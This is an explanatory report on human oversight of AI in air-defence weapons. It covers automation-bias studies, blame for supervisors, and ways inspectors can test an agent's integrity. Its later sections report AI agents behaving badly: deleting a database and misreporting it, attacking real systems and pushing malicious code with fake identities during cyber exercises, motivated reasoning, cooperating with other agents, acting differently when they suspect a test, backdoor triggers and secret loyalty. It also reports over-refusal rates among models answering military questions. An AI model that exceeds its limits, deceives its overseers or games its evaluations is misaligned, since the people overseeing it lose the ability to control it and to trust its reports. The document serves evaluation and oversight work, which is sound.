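Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory quality inspectors, deciding whether rectangles on a screen were good items or defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an imperfect system had classified each one. Each student made 100 decisions with a poor system and 100 with a good one, and the researchers made the lengths harder to tell apart for half of the students.

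| Student's own ability | System's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order correctly, and three of the four figures were fairly close. The exception was the students with low ability and a good system, who had nearly four times the influence they should have had. They overestimated themselves and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

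A second experiment, with 30 more students who all had low ability, found the same thing. Their measured share was 43%, compared with a predicted 12%. These students also used a system that was just as good at telling items apart but was set to avoid missing defects, so it also flagged 65% of the good items. With that system, their measured share rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

In these experiments, the danger was too much human influence. A reviewer who demanded that the airbase supervisor have a larger share of the influence could make the team less accurate. But the students had up to 30 seconds to look at each rectangle and found out immediately whether they were right, so they could learn how far to trust the system. By contrast, a supervisor who refuses a launch may never find out what the drone was.

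### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran one of the largest experiments on military decisions, with 9,000 adults split about evenly among nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They were then given advice that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

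People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a supervisor more trusting of an algorithm's advice. Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, because some of the advice was right.

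A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public with similar ages and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public.

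These figures look low partly because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, while the public largely ignored this. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The test also did not reproduce the lack of sleep or competing alerts that operators may face.

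*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it could be wrong.

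When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67% of the time in the second, with 423 people online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People still reversed 65% of the time when the machine communicated only through a text box.

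The researchers did not try to imitate how armed forces identify targets, so these figures do not measure a drone crew's error rate. The ability to check probably explains much of the difference from the West Point result. The cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and nobody told them afterwards whether they or the robot had been right. People in that position have little reason to prefer their own judgment. The airbase supervisor will be in much the same position if she sees only a dot on a screen with the agent's label next to it.

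Experience helps people catch a system's mistakes, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

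Other recent work found more resistance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, participants facing an ethical dilemma often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), 57 computer science students disagreed more often with advice about cyber threats when they thought it came from AI. People's written accounts of their trust in a machine are weaker evidence than how they act when it contradicts them, but these results make it plausible that people defer more on questions of perception, where they expect a machine to be good, than on moral ones. If so, the supervisor is more likely to accept a wrong label than a recommendation to risk civilian lives, even though the wrong label may make the launch look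 harmless.

### Approving under pressure

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought it was heading for them. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

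The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. A person had the authority to hold fire on the Tornado, but the crew had no second source of information, so holding fire meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong. More time would have helped mainly if they could have used it to check with someone else.

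When a system produces many targets, the supervising human may have too little time to judge each one. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. In the Lieber Institute article on American policy, Mako and Al-Thani treat this as evidence that a flexible standard of human judgment can become a formality in a long war.

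The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that the attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The decision would then be the commanders', but it would be just as serious. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and if 10% were wrong and he caught none of them, 18 people would be on the list by mistake. If commanders knew the error rate and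 designed the process around it, they decided to accept those mistakes, and the officer who approved the targets had little part in that decision. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without records of how long each review took and what the officer looked at.

People can also die when operators wrongly distrust a system. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

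### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can become "moral crumple zones". When the system fails, the nearest human gets the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The light in the control room showed only whether the system had ordered the valve to close. It had, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They then cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident much worse. The people who designed the control panel had made this error likely, but it was easy to call it operator error.

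The supervisor in the airbase table could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Her name is next to the interceptor and her approval is in the log, so an inquiry will identify her long before the engineer who chose the training data. Douer and Meyer describe one way this happens, a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without enough authority to carry it out. They also note that someone with full authority may still have very little effect on the outcome because of how the system works.

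A supervisor who has little effect on the outcome is not always blameless, however. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, which makes the driver look like a crumple zone. But investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road.

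A supervisor with a share of 0.02 might have had two seconds and a blank screen, or she might have had five minutes and three cameras but didn't look. It would be fair to blame her for the launch only in the second case. The share doesn't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to find out what the supervisor could have done, preferably before anyone is killed.

### What a reviewer can check

Suppose an inspector from outside the base is reviewing the interceptor in approval mode, in which the agent recommends a launch and the supervisor must confirm it. The inspector should first measure how long the supervisor has for each decision, from the moment the alert appears to the last moment at which refusing would still make a difference. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that control is meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the incoming information and decide.

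If a drone flies at 60 metres a second, the radar picks it up 3 kilometres away, and the base must launch before the drone is within 1 kilometre, the base has about 33 seconds. The agent takes three seconds to classify the drone, which leaves the supervisor 30. That may be enough to look at a camera and check a flight schedule. If twenty drones arrive together, she has a second and a half for each, which is barely enough to press the button. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) describes a similar danger, that a fighter pilot supervising drones may overlook one civilian aircraft in a list of targets because of the rush.

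The inspector also needs to know what the supervisor can find out without relying on the agent. *Who is controlling whom?* (2023) describes a defence system that must bring down a drone carrying a bomb before it reaches a stadium. The system calculates where the wreckage would do least harm, and an operator can accept its choice or pick another site. But the operator chooses among sites the system offers, using the system's estimates. If its population data were out of date, the estimates for every site could be wrong in the same way.

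At the airbase, a direct line to the hospital or a second camera that bypasses the agent's software would count as independent information, but a larger view of the agent's own video feed would not. The inspector can test this by hiding the agent's labels for an hour and asking the supervisor to classify the drones herself. If she does no better than guessing, she can't check the agent's classifications, and her approval adds nothing to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This is worth doing when she has 30 seconds to decide, but a second and a half is too short for it.

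Planting errors is the most revealing check. In an exercise with the launcher disconnected, the inspector shows two supervisors the same 200 drone tracks, 20 of them deliberately mislabeled. Each supervisor overrides the agent 20 times.

| | Wrong labels corrected, out of 20 | Right labels overridden, out of 180 | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| First supervisor | 16 | 4 | 8 |
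| Second supervisor | 2 | 18 | 36 |

Both would have a share of about 0.47 under the Douer and Meyer formula if the recommendations and the overrides were evenly balanced between firing and holding. But the first supervisor removed more than half of the agent's mistakes, while the second nearly doubled them. The second overrode 10% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, as someone choosing at random would. An overall override rate would not have shown any of this.

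Some of the planted errors should be hostile drones that the agent fails to flag, because a test with only false alarms would miss supervisors who never look unless the agent tells them to. The supervisors should know that the exercise contains errors, but not where. The exercise should also begin with a long run of correct labels, as the mammogram experiment did, since people check less when a machine has always been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Twenty errors is a small sample. A supervisor who catches 16 might have a true detection rate anywhere from a little over half to more than 90%, so the inspector should repeat the test before drawing firm conclusions about one person.

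Repeating the test is also useful because a supervisor may come to defer to the system more, or less, after a few quiet months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to the recommendations of a risk assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. Between tests, the inspector can examine a sample of the launches the supervisor approved, as well as those she refused, to see whether she looked at anything before agreeing.

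Workload can undo good results from any of these checks. The inspector should count how many alerts the supervisor handles in an hour, note her other duties and how long she has been awake, and run part of the test at the end of a night shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested people looking for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. Tired people became more confident in their false alarms. The cues kept detection from getting worse with fatigue but didn't improve performance when people were alert. A tired supervisor may therefore feel sure of a mistake, and asking how confident she is won't reveal it. Cutting staff can also add to the workload. With Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used twenty people for targeting work that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq.

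The base can also unintentionally discourage overrides. If the commander praises fast approvals, or if every refusal means an hour of paperwork while an approval needs one click, supervisors will learn to approve. Nicholas George Carroll argues in The Forge, an Australian defence website, that commanders should treat questioning a machine's output as good leadership, not insubordination. A practical way to do this is to require a short written reason for every decision, whether approval or refusal, when there is time to write one.

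Good marks on one check can't make up for failing another, so combining the results into one score can mislead. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for human control over cyber weapons. Understanding the system and predicting it each count for 25%, the ability to override it for 30%, and time to intervene and later auditing for 10% each. A weapon that left its supervisor no time to intervene could still score 0.9 out of 1. It would be safer to set a minimum for each check and not count the supervisor as a safeguard if she falls below any of them.

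At the airbase, the supervisor might pass every check for a single drone but fail the one for time when facing a swarm of twenty. The commander then shouldn't pretend that someone is approving each shot. She could add staff, forbid launches against swarms, or have the supervisor decide only whether to switch the interceptor to automatic for the next few minutes, which there is time to do. With the last option, nobody could later cite twenty clicks in the log as proof that a person had judged each target.

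## Testing the agent's integrity

While the interceptor is on automatic, nobody judges individual shots, so the base relies on the agent to stay within its limits and log its actions truthfully. The commander needs evidence that it will before she allows that mode. The easiest evidence to get is the opinion of the people who work with the agent, but this only shows how trustworthy the agent seems to them.

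### Why impressions are a poor test

In a 2021 experiment, US Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons and colleagues studied what makes people trust a security robot that can use force. They showed 320 people a video of a robot that checked visitors' credentials at an entrance and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The experiment combined four conditions for the robot's reliability with four for its stated intentions towards people. Reliability affected how trustworthy the robot seemed and how willing people were to depend on it. Stated intentions also affected how trustworthy it seemed. This should worry buyers, because a manufacturer can program a robot to state any intentions.

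Gallimore and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a similar video that left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women rated the robot as more trustworthy than men did.

Guards who had worked beside a robot for months would probably judge it more accurately than people who had watched a video. But guards mostly learn how well the robot finds intruders, and seldom have a reason to compare its log with what happened.

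People react differently to dishonesty than to mistakes. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) asked participants to assess a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the applicant was accused of doing it on purpose. One explanation is that people forgive a single failure of skill but take one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character. In a 2019 experiment by Sarah Sebo and colleagues, 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. They were most likely to retaliate when the breach seemed to be one of integrity and the robot denied it.

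These experiments are about regaining trust, and a false denial can regain it as well as a true one. If the airbase agent fires at a drone beyond the line and logs it as inside, the commander should ignore any apology and find out what caused the false entry. Unlike a missed drone, a false entry also calls for suspending more than the interceptor, because the same software writes the log for every other function.

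It is more useful to ask experienced people what an agent ought to do. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 employees of the American company Sonalysts who had military backgrounds. They rated what an autonomous teammate in a research simulator must be able to do, with 5 as the strongest agreement:

- tell teammates about progress and changes (4.67)
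- accept guidance as priorities change (4.50)
- keep to a chain of command (4.25)
- monitor and report its own status accurately (4.25)
- warn teammates when it is likely to fail (4.25)

The differences between these scores mean little because the scores come from 12 people at one company who had little or no experience of autonomous agents. But each item can become a test. For example, an inspector could check the chain of command by having the network operator, who has no authority over the launcher, order the agent to fire.

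### Keeping to orders and the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent should be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to do anything illegal for them. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

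Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this unnecessary, because the models can already read a law and reason about how it applies. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on agents. This would give courts a standard for judging what an agent did, but people would still need duties of their own.

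The case for refusal is strongest when an order is plainly criminal. American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. In October 1956, Israeli border police enforcing a curfew at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers who were coming home from work and had not heard about the curfew. Officers in nearby villages had the same orders but let people through, which agents that obeyed every order would not have done.

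The military objection is that a commander can't rely on a weapon that may refuse to fire. Refusal can also kill people, for instance if an interceptor lets an armed drone reach a barracks. An enemy who knew what made the agent refuse could imitate it, perhaps by broadcasting a hospital's identification code from an attack drone. The agent may also know less about the wider plan than the person giving the order.

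Some evidence suggests that unwanted refusals are a problem. In 2026 Jack FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds models for soldiers, tested 31 public models on legitimate military questions. Army and special forces veterans developed the test. The highest outright refusal rate was about 98%. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, but the rate is high enough to matter. However, those models were reacting to violent or military subjects, not applying the law of war, so an agent that refuses only what the law plainly forbids would refuse far less often.

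A workable rule would follow military law by presuming that orders are lawful, and would let the agent question an order without refusing it:

| Order to the airbase agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Fire at a hostile drone inside the permitted zone | Obey |
| Fire at a drone that broadcasts the hospital's code, because police have reported it stolen | Point out the code, ask the supervisor to confirm, then obey and log the exchange |
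| Fire at a pilot parachuting from a stricken aircraft | Refuse and alert the commander |

The commander can learn beforehand which orders the agent will refuse, which answers much of the objection that refusals make it unreliable. A steel stop that keeps a launcher from turning towards a housing area also prevents some orders from being carried out, and nobody would call the launcher unreliable because of it. Each request for confirmation adds a few seconds, so the commander has to decide how long the agent should wait and what it should do if nobody answers.

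The agent would also have to recognise an unlawful order. John Mavi, Diana Găitan and Sergio Coronado (2025) gave eight leading language models requests that plainly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, but the researchers found weaknesses when requests used technical language or asked for computer code. Real unlawful orders are more likely to resemble these requests, since an officer who wants to commit a crime will probably send coordinates and a time without describing the victims.

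An inspector should therefore disconnect the launcher, give orders in their normal format, and supply the evidence that the target is unlawful through other data. The test should also include many lawful orders, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unlawful ones. The inspector should repeat the test after every modification to the airbase agent, because someone able to modify it might also be able to remove its refusal of unlawful orders. FitzGerald and colleagues raised one model's answer rate by about 66 percentage points by editing out its tendency to refuse.

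### Reporting truthfully

An agent can misdescribe its own work even when nobody intends to deceive. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

Some models also omit from their reports things they wrote in their reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether models made by the American company Anthropic would continue sabotage that had begun earlier in a task. When Mythos Preview did so, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5–8%. The institute does not know what caused the difference. These percentages cover only cases in which a model continued the sabotage, so they don't show how often its ordinary reports are false.

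An agent's reasoning can also be misleading, just as its report can. In September 2026, Anthropic reassessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In July the company had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

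The worst of these incidents involved Mythos 5, a later model. It published a malicious software package that real systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed this, because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as simulated. The company's new monitors, which can block a model while it is working, caught these behaviours reliably. Questioning Mythos 5 afterwards was little more reliable than reading its reasoning, since it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

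The commander should test the airbase agent's reports against evidence that the agent doesn't produce. An inspector can cover a camera for ten minutes and see whether the log records the gap. She can count the missiles left in the launcher and compare the radar's recording with the positions in the log. She can also give the agent a task it can't complete, such as inspecting a gate that its vehicle can't reach, and see whether it reports the failure. An agent with a strong incentive to report success is most likely to report falsely in this last test.

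### Detecting tampering

An attacker can corrupt an agent long before it is deployed, for example by altering its training data. If the attacker labelled pictures of one type of attack drone as birds, the agent would ignore that drone but classify everything else well.

In October 2025, UK AISI published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attacks of this kind may be easier than people had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The models learned only to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents.

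A hidden trigger is an input that switches on behaviour the agent otherwise never shows. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against examples of it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

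A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by luck. Suppose the airbase agent lets through any aircraft that broadcasts one particular transponder code. A simulator could try all 4,096 possible codes. But if the trigger also depended on the minute of the day, there would be about 5.9 million combinations (4,096 × 1,440), and ten thousand random tests would have about a 0.17% chance of including the right one.

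Secret loyalty may be even harder to detect. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power using AI systems secretly loyal to it. Such an agent might serve everyone properly for years, then help one general or company executive at a decisive moment. It would not need a fixed trigger if it could work out for itself when to help. This is a forecast rather than a report of a known case, but it gives the commander a reason to ask who could have influenced the agent's training, including supplier staff authorized to work on it.

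A base can check where its software comes from and control who changes it, but each check leaves something out:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on the software | A change made after the supplier signed it | Anything wrong before then |
| Records of where the training data came from | Data from an unapproved source | Poisoned data from an approved one |
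| Approval of every change by two people | A change by one insider or with one stolen password | A harmful change that looks routine to both |
| Repeating the tests after each update | New behaviour in situations the tests cover | A trigger that nobody tried |
| Comparing the agent with another supplier's | Different labels for the same drone | A fault that both agents share |

Investigators with deeper access to a model are more likely to find a problem. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that had been given a hidden objective. Three teams had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only question the model and failed. An airbase that buys a finished agent is in much the same position as the fourth team. Because testing the agent from outside cannot replace inspecting the model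 and its training data, the commander should want a contract that lets independent investigators inspect both.

Tests after delivery are still worth repeating because some tampering is crude. If an intruder adds an enemy drone to the friendly list, anyone can spot the change by comparing today's list with the one the commander approved.

### The British test of July 2026

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows how an agent's integrity can fail without any tampering. In late July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which seven AI models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out what the models could do.

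In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When these failed, it submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 called the problems a reviewer found an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

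Nobody had told the model to deceive people. The institute attributes the behaviour to the agent trying to complete a hard task, which configuration errors sometimes made harder. In some runs, the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of ten such runs. But this doesn't explain every case, because UK AISI also saw unauthorised actions in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

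This is a realistic danger at an airbase too. If the commander orders the agent to let no drone through, and her other limits make that impossible against a large swarm, the agent has to fail at the task or break a limit. She should state whether the order or the limits come first, and then test the agent in a situation where it can't satisfy both.

The agents also helped one another. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this cooperation, so a base with several agents needs to test them together.

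The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that a lack of it was the common failure in this and similar incidents.

### Replaying the incident

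*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model really believed the maintainer was simulated. A model working for many hours periodically replaces its record of past work with a shorter summary. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

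With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. That section was in the model's own summary, and the prohibition might have worked better as an instruction from the user.

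The gap between an agent's answers and its actions matters most to an inspector. An agent could answer every question about the airbase's rules correctly and still break them during a long, difficult shift. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in five other models when the researchers asked whether continuing would harm a real person. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, including Mythos 5, so the size of the gap depends partly on the question.

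Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was artificial, although it was released in June 2026. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

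The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". If the model were simply bad at weighing evidence, one would expect some of its errors to point the other way. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer errors of this kind. The researchers suspect the cause is that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to show this. Anthropic, which has that information, could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its own earlier incidents.

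### How newer models behaved

The researchers next built 100 simulated exercises in which a model could attack an unrelated third party. They ran each one two to five times with every model. The Opus and Mythos models come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason its reasoning gave for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
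| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A buyer should not treat Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 alike, even though both scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might carry out an easier one. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of working memory.

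Even so, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is striking, because Anthropic had judged their behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable before it released Mythos 5. Its interpretability analyses, which examine a model's internal workings, had indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the earlier incidents. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

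The choice of test also affects how good the newer models look. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In the British exercises, Opus 5 scored 1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3%. Both tests showed a large improvement, but a buyer who saw only the British figures might think the problem had almost disappeared.

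### When the agent suspects a test

A newer model may behave better because it has more integrity, or because it more often recognises that someone is testing it. The possibility of a test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the British runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that later Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested, and could not tell how much of the improvement in behaviour came from that awareness.

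According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Anthropic found some support for this in a separate test, where more alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, reduced biased reasoning. But that doesn't show how the models would behave if they were sure nobody was testing them.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it breaks its limits in 1% of all tests, every violation comes from the 10% it failed to recognise, so its rate in those is 10%. In general, the rate when unaware is:

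v = b / (1 − a)

Here b is the rate of violations across all tests and a is the share of tests the agent recognises. If it recognised 99% of 300 tests and broke no rule in any of them, only three tests would provide much evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

The formula assumes that the agent behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. This may make the estimate of its conduct elsewhere too pessimistic, because the agent might have behaved well even if it had not noticed the test. On the other hand, a count of recognised tests based on the agent's reasoning may be too low, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always state that it was aware of being tested.

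A model can also look worse in a test because it recognizes the simulation. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated. It may have attacked more often because it thought nobody could get hurt, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, because models sometimes mistake reality for a simulation. They cite an OpenAI finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from actual use.

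Mistaking a real situation for a test would be especially dangerous in a weapon, because armed forces hold exercises all the time. An agent that has spent months shooting at simulated drones could mistake a real operation for another exercise. The commander should therefore require the same limits in exercises as in operations and count a violation as a failure even if the agent correctly recognised that the target was simulated.

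She can also make tests harder to recognise. An inspector could feed the agent recordings from real shifts and change one detail, such as adding a hospital drone, while a disconnected launcher still reports that it is ready. Tests should happen at irregular times and include long, dull periods, because a shift in which every drone poses an ethical problem doesn't look like normal work. Updates can change the agent's behaviour, and she can't assume somebody else has tested the latest version. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the British institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

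The inspector can measure how much recognizing a test changes the agent's behavior by replaying the same night twice, once as it happened and once with obvious signs of a test, such as round-number coordinates and a drone named "Target 1". If the agent holds fire at the boundary only when those signs are present, the tests it passed earlier are weak evidence of how it will behave on duty.

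## Approving a function and setting its limits

Even if a weapon tests well, government lawyers must review it before a base commander can switch it on, and senior officials may have to approve it for a particular use. The commander then sets narrower limits to suit her own site. She can't go beyond what the lawyers and officials approved, so she needs to know what they considered.

### Legal review

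Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including those that only buy weapons. A country that imports an interceptor therefore needs its own review, although it can use the seller's test data. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy.

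Each state decides who carries out the review, and most use military lawyers with advice from engineers and doctors. The reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with blinding lasers, and whether it causes needless suffering. They also check whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. The review covers the weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. No international body checks the results, states rarely publish them, and many states have no known review procedure.

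Lawyers can review a rifle without knowing much about where soldiers will fire it. But an interceptor that reliably tells attack drones from birds over a desert may fail over a fishing port full of gulls. A useful review of an autonomous weapon therefore specifies the targets, surroundings and level of supervision for which it is approved. The commander using the weapon needs to see those conditions as well as the approval itself.

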